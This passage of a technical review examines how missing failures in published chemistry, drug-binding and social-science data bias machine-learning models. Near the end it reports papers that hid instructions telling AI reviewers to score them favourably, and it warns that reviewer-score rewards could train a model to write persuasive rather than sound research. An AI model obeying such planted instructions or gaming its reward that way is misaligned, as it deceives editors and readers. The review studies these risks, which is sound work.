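| Yield-BERT | 51.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%, give or take 5.5 points with this many pairs, so there was no evidence that any of the models could predict which conditions were better. Picking the more popular conditions did slightly worse than chance, possibly because chemists try the usual conditions first and publish a second set when it works better.

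Even a perfect model would have got some pairs wrong. Voinarovska and colleagues found that repeated yield measurements of the same reaction have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, conditions with a measured yield 10 points higher are better only about two times in three. But many gaps were presumably larger, and noise alone is unlikely to reduce a good model's accuracy to 50%.

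Beker and colleagues think the cause is partly circular. Chemists look up the conditions others have used, choose the most common ones, and publish the result, which makes those conditions more common still. They also choose whatever they already have in the lab. These reasons can't be inferred from the structure of the molecules.

Other models have learned from signs of how a result came to be published. *The Importance of Data in Chemistry* (Fedorov, 2024) describes work on about 2,000 published nickel-catalysed couplings, where the most important features implicitly encoded the scale of the reaction or the type of publication. Data on drug binding contain similar shortcuts.

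### Treating unpublished reactions as unknown

Most unpublished reactions are untested rather than failed, so Boser and colleagues use positive-unlabeled learning, which treats them as cases of unknown status. They start from the formula for a constant reporting probability and no false reports:

P(s=1|x) = c P(y=1|x)

Here x represents the substrates and conditions, and c is the probability that a successful reaction is published. If c is the same for every reaction, the ranking of reactions stays correct. Researchers call this assumption "selected completely at random" because it treats published successes as a random sample of all successes.

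Published chemistry is a poor fit for this assumption. A success gets into print only if somebody tries the reaction and then publishes it, so c is the product of those two chances. In this invented example, a standard solvent competes with an unusual one:

| | Standard solvent | Unusual solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate pairs for which it would work | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those that someone has tried | 40% | 5% |
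| Share of tried successes that reach print | 80% | 80% |
| Substrate pairs with a published success | 19.2% | 3.2% |

The unusual solvent works more often, but a model trained on the literature would predict that the standard one is six times as likely to succeed. In this example, chemists publish the same share of successes with both solvents, so the whole error comes from how often they try each one. In the formula, c is 0.32 for the standard solvent and 0.04 for the unusual one.

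The chance of publication also depends on the yield. Boser and colleagues count any yield above 20% as a success, but chemists are much more likely to submit a reaction with a 90% yield to a journal than one with a 25% yield.

Beker and colleagues' solvent table includes one of the few attempts to use a positive-unlabeled correction on the real literature. The network with the correction scored 42.1%, slightly below the simple network's 45.8%. This is weak evidence about whether the correction works, because the score counts only the solvent the chemists used. The network got no credit if its first choice was a different solvent that would have worked just as well.

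### How PAYN finds probable failures

Boser and colleagues' method, called PAYN for "Positivity is All You Need", tries to recover failures from data that contain only successes. They tested it on high-throughput datasets, where they knew the result of every reaction. Their main example is a set of 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig couplings that Ahneman and colleagues published in 2018. The procedure has five steps:

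1. They split the training reactions into two groups. From one they delete every failure, which leaves a set of known successes like the ones in journals. The other becomes the unlabeled pool, with successes and failures mixed together and the results hidden.
2. They take a random sample of the known successes and hide these "spies" in the pool.
3. They train a classifier to tell the remaining known successes from the reactions in the pool. It gives each reaction a score for how much it resembles a known success.
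4. They look at the scores of the spies and set a threshold that 95% of them exceed. With 100 spies, five would fall below it.
5. They label every reaction in the pool that scores below the threshold a "reliable negative", meaning a probable failure, and discard the rest of the pool as undecided. A second model then learns to predict yields from the known successes and these probable failures.

The method needs spies because nobody knows what score a hidden success will get. Training the classifier lowers the scores of everything in the pool, including reactions that work. The spies are successes in the same pool, so their scores show how much successes are affected. If 95% of the spies score above a threshold, about 95% of the other successes in the pool should too.

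On Ahneman and colleagues' data, 91% of the reactions that PAYN labeled as failures really had failed (its precision), and it found 66% of all the failures in the pool (its recall). Boser and colleagues also give an error figure of 14.2%. If that is the share of the pool made up of failures the method missed, then 1,000 reactions would divide up roughly like this:

| | Labeled a failure | Discarded as undecided |
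|---|---|---|
| 418 that failed | 276 | 142 |
| 582 that worked | 27 | 555 |

By this count, PAYN mislabeled 27 of 582 successes, or just under 5%, which is what the threshold is designed to allow. Labeling every reaction in the pool a failure would have been correct for only 42% of them.

### The effect on yield prediction

To measure the practical benefit, Boser and colleagues trained three models to predict yields. One had only the known successes, one also had PAYN's probable failures, and one had the true results for the whole training set. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

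| Buchwald–Hartwig dataset | Successes only | With PAYN | All results known | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahneman and colleagues | 11.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 61% |
| Neves and colleagues | 27.9 | 12.3 | 7.05 | 75% |

The gains were smaller elsewhere. PAYN closed 47% of the gap on 779 nickel-catalysed reactions and 33% on 5,760 Suzuki couplings, where the error fell by only 1.6 points. Boser and colleagues suspect that successes and failures look more alike in the Suzuki data, at least in the simple description of molecules they used. They also point out that the model trained on all the results had more data, which accounts for part of its lead.

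The largest gain should be judged against the dataset's high failure rate. Up to 97% of the reactions that PAYN labeled as failures in Neves and colleagues' data had failed, but so had more than 71% of all the reactions in that dataset. Labeling the whole pool as failures would have been right most of the time. Ismail and colleagues recommend comparing every new yield model with simple alternatives, and a model trained on those all-failure labels would be a good one to include here.

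### From simulated bias to real journals

Boser and colleagues describe their simulated bias as more severe than the real one, because they removed every failure and journals print a few. But among successes, the simulated bias is much milder than the bias in the literature. The known successes were a random sample of all successes in the dataset, so c was the same for all of them, as the formula requires. The experiments therefore show that PAYN can recover failures when the reporting rule is known and suits the method.

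In the literature, the spies would be published reactions, with the usual solvents and respectable yields. Successes with unusual solvents would resemble them less and tend to score lower. Suppose 200 of the 582 successes in the table used rarely published conditions, and 60% of them fell below the threshold, compared with 5% of the others. PAYN would then mislabel about 139 successes instead of 27, and its precision would drop from 91% to about 67%. Users would see no sign of the problem, because 95% of the spies would still pass.

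A yield model trained on those labels would learn to predict that unusual conditions fail, and chemists who relied on it would have even less reason to try them.

The pool would also be different, because a developer working from the literature would have to invent the untested reactions. In the tests, the pool consisted of reactions robots had run, nearly all of them combinations somebody had considered worth including. If the invented reactions were random combinations, almost all would fail, which Boser and colleagues see as an advantage because the pool would contain few hidden successes. But these reactions would also be easy to recognize as ones no chemist would attempt. The method could then have very high precision while teaching a model little about the plausible reactions chemists need help with.

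### Learning from which molecules appear together

Another approach treats chemists' choices as evidence. Papers on a new reaction usually include a table of 10 to 30 substrates on which it worked. Gao, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate Scope Contrastive Learning*, reasoned that molecules in the same table probably react in similar ways, since the same conditions worked for all of them. They trained a network on 6,919 such tables to place molecules from the same table close together and molecules from different tables far apart. Within a table, the distances reflect differences in yield.

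They then used the network's description of each molecule to predict yields for a later reaction that was not in the training data. The predictions explained 51% of the variation in yield, compared with 57% for a model based on a property from quantum calculations. Published successes therefore contain information about how molecules react. But this network describes only one of the substrates, and chemists' habits can affect which molecules share a table. The network therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing between a popular solvent and a rare one.

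### Running and publishing the failures

The more direct remedy is to record failures. Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments* reports that Glorius, one of PAYN's developers, and colleagues have asked chemists to publish their worst results along with their best. Companies can release a lot of data at once. Working with the drug company Pfizer, King-Smith, Berritt and colleagues (2024) released more than 39,000 high-throughput reactions in *Probing the chemical 'reactome' with high-throughput experimentation data*.

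Failures are less useful if the record doesn't explain them. Fedorov points out that a yield of 0% may mean that the substrates never reacted, that they turned into something else, or that the chemist made a mistake. He suggests requiring chemists to complete a drop-down menu before they can close an experiment in an electronic notebook.

Recording failures is also not enough to make a model accurate. The AstraZeneca notebooks included many failures, but the best of Saebi and colleagues' standard models explained only about 27% of the variation in yield, compared with 95% for the best model on a high-throughput set of the same kind of reaction. The main difference is probably that the notebooks' 781 reactions were drawn from about 470 million possible combinations, whereas the high-throughput set covered nearly all of its 3,960.

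Training on failures seems to help most when successes are scarce. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a small dataset derived from computed predictions to predict reaction products. With 22 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone left accuracy unchanged at 54.9%, while a method that also learned from 748 failures reached 58.6%. With 220 successes, ordinary training reached 68.5% and the method that used failures reached 63.2%. On real high-throughput data with few successes, using failures added only about 1.4 points on the test set.

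Too many failures in the training data can cause the opposite error. Ismail and colleagues trained a model on a high-throughput dataset dominated by low yields and tested it on 187 reactions from outside that dataset. The model predicted a yield below 50% for all of them, including many that had worked well.

Beker and colleagues propose that robots repeat published reactions under several sets of conditions, including ones that chemists seldom use. This addresses both biases, because the experimenter decides what to try and the robot records whatever happens. The approach can't cover all of chemistry, though. Voinarovska and colleagues cite an estimate that understanding every variable in a Suzuki coupling of a single pair of substrates would take six billion experiments. High-throughput equipment is also too expensive for most research groups, which is why Boser and colleagues want to make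 better use of the literature.

A small number of experiments could at least show whether PAYN works on real publications. Someone could apply it to the literature and run a random sample of 100 reactions that it labels as failures. If its precision were still 91%, about 91 (±6) would fail, compared with about 67 (±9) if its precision were 67%. Voinarovska and colleagues describe a group that ran more than 1,500 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions in less than a day.

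## Drug binding: learning which molecules have been studied

Published data on drug binding have the same two gaps as published data on reactions. Nobody has tested most of the combinations, and researchers often leave out the ones that didn't bind. Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a particular protein, so drug developers want to predict which molecules bind to which proteins before they pay for experiments. Each training example pairs a molecule with a protein, and y is 1 if they bind.

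The labels come from databases such as ChEMBL and BindingDB, which collect measurements from papers and patents. A common measurement is the dissociation constant, Kd, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein's binding sites. A low Kd means tight binding. Developers choose a cut-off and label molecule-protein pairs with a Kd below it as positive and those above it as negative.

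### Why a few proteins have most of the records

*Beyond Random Splits* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases into 718,800 measured pairs, about 0.07% of those possible among the 273,528 molecules and 3,704 proteins covered. Some proteins have far more measurements than others. *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the most-studied proteins have over 1,000 recorded partners, while only about 16% of the molecules have more than one record.

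Drug research naturally produces this pattern. Once a laboratory finds a molecule that binds to a protein involved in a disease, chemists make many variants of it and test them on the same protein. These variants often bind too, so the protein ends up with many positive records. Failures are also less likely to appear, since researchers typically disclose measurements only for known binders, as Avdiunina, Jamal and colleagues note in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2025).

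In Chung and colleagues' data, 85.7% of the pairs fall below 10,000 nanomolar (nM), a generous cut-off for binding. Screens that test whole libraries of molecules find binders far less often. *Hermes* (Kleinsasser, Halverson and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of such screens with 13,480 binders and 7.68 million non-binders, or about one binder in 570. The odds of binding are therefore about 6 in the databases and 0.0018 in the screens. By the selection formula, a pair that binds is roughly 3,400 times as likely to enter the databases as one that doesn't. This figure is crude because the two collections cover different proteins and define binding differently. It also combines the chemists' choice of what to test with their choice of what to publish.

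The share of positives depends heavily on the cut-off. The median in Chung and colleagues' data is about 330 nM, so with a cut-off of 100 nM, most of the same pairs would count as negative.

### The degree ratio

*Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind* (Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether models learn chemistry from such data or just learn which molecules and proteins have positive records. The study used a BindingDB benchmark with 10,416 molecules and 1,391 proteins. Most of the molecules (6,539) had only negative records. But proteins and molecules with more records tended to have a lower average Kd, which means tighter binding, so their records were more often positive. The rank correlation between number of records and average Kd was −0.47 for proteins and −0.29 for molecules.

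They measured this imbalance with the degree ratio, which is the number of positive records divided by the number of all records:

ρ = k⁺ / (k⁺ + k⁻)

For example, the molecule Ripk1-IN-7 has one positive record and two negative ones, so its degree ratio is 1/3. About 92% of the molecules in the benchmark have records of only one kind, which makes their ratio 0 or 1.

A model can score well using only each protein's ratio of positive to negative records. Suppose a protein has 100 records, 90 of them positive, and a random split puts 80 in the training data and 20 in the test. About 18 of those 20 will be positive, and a model that has learned that this protein usually binds will get those 18 right without using any information about the molecule.

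### Three tests of DeepPurpose

DeepPurpose is a library of deep networks that predict binding from a molecule's chemical structure and a protein's amino acid sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues compared its best network with a coverage-only baseline that used only the number of positive and negative records for each molecule and protein. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen binding pair above a randomly chosen non-binding one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

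| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Record counts only |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Molecule and protein both in the training data | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Protein absent from the training data | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Molecule and protein both absent | 0.61 | 0.50 |

When both the molecule and the protein are new, the baseline has no records to use, so it gives every pair the same probability and must score 0.50. DeepPurpose scored 0.61, so it may have learned a little that carries over to new pairs, but the standard deviation across five runs was 0.07.

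Another test shuffled the structures and sequences in the training set, so that each molecule and protein kept its own positive and negative records but got the structure or sequence of another. The score barely fell, from 0.86 to 0.84. Apparently the network can use even a wrong structure to identify a molecule, then base its prediction on whether that molecule's other records were positive or negative.

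This test retrained the network on shuffled data, so, like a partial-input baseline, it mainly tests the benchmark. The original network's predictions for proteins closely followed their degree ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which is better evidence about that network. Together with the drop on new pairs, this correlation makes it very likely that DeepPurpose relied mostly on the ratios.

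A more advanced network, MolTrans, had the same problem. It scored 0.95 when both molecule and protein were in the training data and 0.57 when neither was.

### AI-Bind

Chatterjee and colleagues then built AI-Bind, which tries to remove the shortcut by giving molecules and proteins both binding and non-binding labels. Like positive-unlabeled learning, it has to find probable negatives among untested pairs. To do this, it uses a network where each link is a known binding pair. If molecule A binds protein 1, protein 1 also binds molecule B, and B binds protein 2, then A is three links from protein 2. AI-Bind randomly selects pairs seven links apart and labels them as not binding. It then drops every molecule and protein that still has only one kind of label.

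The other change is that AI-Bind learns to describe molecules and proteins without binding labels. It uses two existing tools. One treats fragments of a molecule like words in a sentence and learns which ones occur together, and the other does the same with triplets of amino acids in a protein. They learned from 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins, far more than have binding records. A small network then learns to predict binding from these descriptions.

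On pairs where both the molecule and the protein were new, AI-Bind scored 0.75, DeepPurpose 0.65, MolTrans 0.61 and the record counts 0.50. Chatterjee and colleagues credit the balanced negatives for DeepPurpose's improvement from 0.61 to 0.65, but the test pairs changed along with the training data, so its two scores aren't comparable.

They also checked AI-Bind's predictions for proteins involved in COVID-19 against docking, a computer simulation of how a molecule fits a protein. Of the 84 top predictions that docking could test, 74 met the cut-off for binding, which was −1.75 kcal/mol (lower means tighter). This is weaker support than it sounds, because the pairs AI-Bind ranked least likely to bind had a median of −3.0, so at least half of them also met the cut-off. The top predictions fit much better, with a median of −7.65, but docking is itself a model and can't serve as a reference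 measurement.

### What network distance measures

The presumed negatives are AI-Bind's main weakness. Two groups of molecules and proteins can be far apart in the network because they don't bind to each other, or because the chemists who study one group have never tested the other. A model trained on these labels could learn which kinds of molecules and proteins are studied together. This would also raise its test score, since many of the test's negatives are pairs at least 11 links apart.

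Chatterjee and colleagues justify the distance by showing that, beyond seven links, the average measured inhibition constant (similar to Kd) exceeds a million nM, which is far too weak to count as binding. But that average covers only pairs somebody chose to measure. If it is an ordinary mean, a few very weak pairs could also dominate it. For example, if 80 pairs have a constant of 100 nM and 20 have a constant of 10 million nM, the mean is about 2 million nM even though four fifths of the pairs bind well.

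In *Benchmarking Sequence-Based Compound–Protein Interaction Prediction through Constructing a Debiased Data Set CDPN* (2025), Hao, Li and colleagues object that AI-Bind can draw negatives only from the roughly 8,000 molecules in its network, and that models trained on its data did poorly on unseen proteins. Their method limits how many similar molecules each protein can have and takes presumed negatives from groups of molecules with no record for that protein.

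To show the shortcut's effect in practice, they first had a standard model, GraphDTA, score a library of 10,240 varied molecules against proteins whose records were over 80% positive. The top tenth of the library had a median score above 0.9, although very few random molecules should bind any given protein. The scores were much lower when the model was trained on the new data.

Hao and colleagues then retrained ten models and tested them on the DUD-E benchmark. For proteins absent from the training data, eight improved at placing known binders in the top 1% of their rankings. AI-Bind's network improved most, from 2.1 times the rate expected by chance to 9.3 times. However, nobody tested most of DUD-E's non-binders either. Its designers chose molecules that look unlike the known binders, and Hao and colleagues' presumed negatives also come from unfamiliar groups. Some of the improvement may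 therefore come from learning to reject unfamiliar molecules.

### Newer models and better-studied proteins

Recent models such as Boltz-2 and Nesso-1 predict the shape that a protein and molecule form together and how tightly they bind. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) audited both models by counting how many structures of related proteins were public by 2019. The correlation between Nesso-1's predictions and the measurements was about 0.1 for the least-studied protein families and about 0.5 for the most-studied ones. A simple model trained on other families showed no such rise. On families with five or fewer structures, it scored 0.41, while Nesso-1 scored 0.32. Boltz-2 showed a similar pattern to Nesso-1 in a smaller sample.

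Another model received only the protein as input, so it could not distinguish good molecules from bad ones. With a random split, its predictions still correlated with the measurements at about 0.64. When whole protein families were held out, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of structures is only a proxy for what was in a model's training data. Well-studied families may also be easier to predict for other reasons. In the related task of predicting where a molecule sits on a protein, giving Boltz-2 the sequences of related proteins raised its success rate on unfamiliar families from 2% to 46%, so some of its failures on those families came from missing inputs.

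There is some evidence that Boltz-2 does more than memorize. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a case where ChEMBL had swapped one molecule's results for two proteins. Boltz-2 had trained on the error but did not repeat it. But this is only one molecule, and the same review reports that changing the amino acids at the binding site hardly affects Boltz-2's predictions. That is odd if the model has learned how binding works.

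Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that about 49% of the cases in a widely used test set closely resembled a case in the accompanying training set. Predicting each test case by averaging the measurements of the five most similar training cases gave a correlation of 0.72, competitive with some published deep networks. After they removed the near-copies, one leading model's score fell almost to the level of this simple average, and another's fell less. Their own model, GEMS, kept its high score, but failed when they removed the protein from its input. So a model can use both the protein and the molecule, at least when its developers design the training data to require it.

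A model can also take a shortcut by inferring which chemist published a molecule. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025), a classifier guessed which of 1,815 prolific authors had published each molecule, and a correct name was among its top five guesses 60% of the time. A second model received only these guesses and the protein's identity, yet it predicted binding activity about as well as a model given the molecule's structure (AUROC of 0.652 against 0.656). Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can succeed by learning which laboratories work on which proteins. But the classifier made its guesses from the molecule's structure, and simple models could recover many structural features from those guesses, so the experiment can't show whether the second model relied on chemists' styles or on the structural information in the guesses.

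### Screens that also record failures

Blevins and Quigley work at Leash Biosciences, which generates its own binding data. The company's model, Hermes, trains on screens in which every molecule carries a DNA barcode. Researchers mix millions of these molecules with a protein, wash away those that don't stick and read the barcodes of the rest. The screens therefore provide negative examples from molecules that nobody would have written a paper about.

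Even with the failures recorded, models could still use shortcuts to score well on the tests. On proteins absent from training, a simple model built to show how well memorization could do scored 0.745, ahead of Hermes at 0.683 and Boltz-2 at 0.639. That test used the same library of molecules as training, and many of the new proteins resembled those in the training data. With a different library, the simple model fell to 0.504, while Hermes scored 0.562 and Boltz-2 0.608.

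### Are tests on unseen molecules standard now?

Tests on unfamiliar molecules or proteins have become common in papers on new models but are not yet standard. *PCIM-DTA* (2026) includes a test where both the molecule and the protein are new. *DCGAT-DTI* (2025) withholds molecules in one test and proteins in another. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction with PIGLET* (2026) reports that many existing models still use random splits of one popular dataset. It adds a test on unfamiliar drugs but argues that a test on unfamiliar proteins is unnecessary, since predicted structures now exist for every human protein. This argument misses the problem, because a protein can have a predicted structure but no binding records.

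The terms for test splits also vary. *MAGC-DTI* (2026) reports a "cold pair split" in which each test pair is new but its molecule and protein may each appear in training with other partners, so a model can still use their degree ratios. In *Beyond unseen entities*, Ru, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a molecule absent from training may still closely resemble one in the training set, and they want developers to report how similar the training and test sets are.

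The choice of test can change which model looks best. Chung and colleagues compared 12 model designs, measuring errors on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength. The average error was 0.95 for new kinds of molecules, 1.30 for new proteins and 1.32 when both were new. Guessing the average for every pair in the full dataset would give an error of 1.52. The design that ranked first on new molecules and first on new proteins came last when both were new.

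## Published studies and citations as targets for language models

Psychologists and neuroscientists leave failed experiments unpublished for much the same reasons as chemists. Language models learn a lot of their science from the published papers, and researchers now use the models to predict how studies will turn out. Here y is 1 if an effect is real, and s is 1 if a paper reports finding it.

### How negative results go missing

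Publication bias means that a study's result affects its chance of publication. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results reach publication, and 48% of those with negative results do. By the selection formula, this roughly doubles the odds that a published trial is positive. If half of 100 trials were positive, 49 positive and 24 negative trials would reach publication, so 67% of the published trials would favour the drug.

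Researchers often don't submit negative results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results (those that showed no clear effect).

Researchers can also report selectively within a paper. They may try several analyses until one is statistically significant, a practice called p-hacking. A result usually counts as significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Researchers may also present something they found in the data as their original prediction. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compares 459 preregistrations (plans filed before data collection) with the papers that followed. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added one,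 and 18% changed a prediction's direction.

Unpublished studies create a selection problem because they are missing from the dataset. A p-hacked finding can be a false report, and recovering the unpublished studies wouldn't correct it.

### Positive results in 96% of papers

Registered Reports help show how much these habits matter, because the journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The result was positive in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

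Unpublished studies alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The odds of a positive result are 0.79 in the first group and 24 in the second. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses and reported the results honestly, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. For the antidepressant trials, the ratio was about two.

Registered reports and ordinary papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that researchers may save registered reports for ideas they doubt, because the journal has promised to publish whatever the result. More careful researchers may also prefer the format. Most of the ordinary papers in Scheel and colleagues' sample came from different journals than the registered reports, and researchers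 writing ordinary papers may list a hypothesis first because the data supported it.

O'Mahony's own comparison avoids the last two problems. It covers every hypothesis in 140 Registered Reports and 241 ordinary papers from the same journals and period. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. The people classifying the papers knew which kind they were reading, and the two kinds may also have differed in how risky their hypotheses were.

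Good hypotheses can't easily explain why 96% of studies on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe repeated statements, reported the effect. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, the share of positive results would only equal the studies' average power, which is their chance of detecting a real effect. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* applies this argument to these studies and cites estimates that put typical power in psychology below 50%.

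The share of positive results also depends on how they are counted. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out that Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive and looked only at the first hypothesis. The 2023 study instead counted nearly every statistical test in 193 ordinary papers and found that 68% were positive. In 193 preregistered papers on similar topics, excluding Registered Reports, the figure was 69%, but this covered only planned hypotheses, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps preregistration made no difference because it doesn't stop researchers from leaving null results unpublished.

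Parapsychology offers an unusual check because most scientists think all its hypotheses are false. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* finds significant results in 28.4% of 232 tests in the field's ordinary papers and 8.4% of 131 tests in its early Registered Reports. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 5%, which is within the uncertainty around the 8.4%. If psychic powers don't exist, the ordinary papers can't have reached a higher rate by testing claims about them that were more often true, so most of the extra positive results probably came from selective analysis and reporting.

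### Asking models what a study found

Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* describes a study led by University College London that used a test called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a neuroscience abstract with the same background and methods, one with the published results and one with plausible results that experts made up. Language models picked the real abstract 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. BrainGPT, a model with extra training in neuroscience, reached 86%.

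The correct answer is the published result in its published wording, even if the finding was a fluke. A model that rejected the finding as a fluke would lose points. A model can do well by knowing what neuroscientists tend to report, and any awkward phrasing in the altered version would also help.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) also used published results as the target. The system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments drawn from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy, and was less accurate on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the experiments found what their authors expected. If 80% of them did, always predicting the expected effect would be right 80% of the time. The model's training data may also have included reports of some of these experiments.

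The best evidence of real predictive ability comes from a project that avoided both problems. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects. They had GPT-4 play the participants and used the difference between its answers across conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

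The target was the measured effect, which differs from the true effect mainly because of chance variation in who took part. GPT-4 can't have memorized the unpublished results, and predicting which findings journals tend to publish would not have produced such a high correlation. But "unpublished" meant only that a study was not public when GPT-4's training data ended. Some of these studies may have appeared in journals later, so they aren't a sample of the studies researchers abandoned.

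In the version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the predicted effects were systematically too large. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, puts the excess at about a factor of two. As with Google Flu Trends, predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be this far off. A researcher who planned a study around an effect twice its real size would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed.

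Publication bias could have caused the overestimates, because published studies tend to be those where chance made the effect look larger. But simulated participants may also just react more uniformly than real ones, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The model also performed worse on 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments against the same outcome, though its correlations were similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that the main archive mixes topics, so a model can raise its score by predicting that some kinds of experiment have larger effects than others. In a megastudy, it has to predict which of several similar messages will work best.

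In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained on raw data instead of published findings. Their dataset has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The label is the answer a person gave, so an experiment that found no effect is as useful as one that found a large effect. On experiments not used in training, the model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. Some selection remains because researchers chose which experiments to run and which data to share.

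Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended these simulations to groups in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, deciding alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with advisers and a leader. The simulated effects were in the same direction as the human ones in all three individual experiments and in five of the six group comparisons.

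This is weaker evidence than the unpublished survey experiments. Guessing would get at least five of six directions right 11% of the time. The original results also came out in 2022 and concerned well-known biases, such as taking more risks when a choice is framed in terms of losses. Group discussion had not significantly weakened those biases, so someone who had read about them and assumed groups behave like individuals might have done as well. Zhu and colleagues combined the simulated answers with a small human sample, which sometimes improved the estimate when the human sample was unrepresentative.

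### Citations and reviews as rewards

A developer could also ignore the results and reward a model for proposing research that other scientists value. Citations, acceptance decisions and reviewers' scores are available in large numbers. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes "AI scientist" systems that generate ideas, run experiments, write papers and already use automated review to select or refine the output.

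Citation counts partly reflect whether a paper's results were positive. O'Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses tended to have more citations, among both Registered Reports and ordinary papers. Citation counts may also partly reflect quality. In a study by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered papers had larger samples than other papers and averaged more citations (18.3 compared with 15.1), even though the two groups had positive results equally often.

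In machine learning research, citations can be a poor guide to correctness. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of these, 76 claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 60 of the 76 made an unfair comparison. Many compared a fast, rough model with a standard solver set to a much higher accuracy, which makes the solver slow. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, the standard method did better in seven.

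Their list of papers includes citation counts. Only one of the ten most-cited papers made a comparison they judged fair, versus 13 of the other 66. The difference could be due to chance, but training a model to propose highly cited work in this field would not have rewarded fair comparisons.

A citation reward also leaves out the attempts that nobody published. Suppose that 1,000 teams try each of two research ideas. Journals publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, and a published failure gets 5 citations:

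| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 600 | 100 |
| Published successes | 540 | 90 |
| Published failures | 40 | 90 |
| Citations per published success | 20 | 60 |
| Citations per published paper | 19 | 32.5 |
| Citations per attempt | 11 | 5.9 |

A model rewarded for the average citations of published papers would learn to propose idea B, even though a team that tries A can expect almost twice as many citations. The papers alone can't reveal this, because they don't include the number of attempts.

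Reviewers' scores arrive much sooner than citations, but van den Akker and colleagues cite research showing that peer reviewers recommend papers with positive results more often. A model can also raise its score through wording alone. Lee reports that some papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to score them favourably. At another conference, a detection company flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Chauhan cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour longer answers and are swayed by the order of the answers.

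A reviewer reads what the model wrote, unlike the resolver in Turtel and colleagues' forecasting system. Training could therefore teach a model to write persuasive papers without improving the research in them.

### Do AI research systems inherit the bias?

Chauhan and Lee both argue that AI research systems will inherit a distorted view of science from a literature that reports too few failures. Chauhan measures the distortion as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate, meaning they hold up when the study is repeated with new data. For psychology, that is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 studies.

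This figure depends heavily on what counts as a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied 13 definitions to a large set of repeated studies and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Subtracting those rates from the same 0.92 would give a gap between 0.17 and 0.63.

Chauhan then argues that AI systems amplify the gap because they retrieve papers that support their hypotheses, summarize them too confidently, and use automated judges that prefer positive claims. Chauhan multiplies the three biases, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, to get an amplification of 2.18. These numbers are assumptions based loosely on other research, and nobody measured them in a working system. The 1.4 for retrieval also rests partly on evidence that journals favour strong results. The original gap already includes that effect,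 so the calculation counts it twice.

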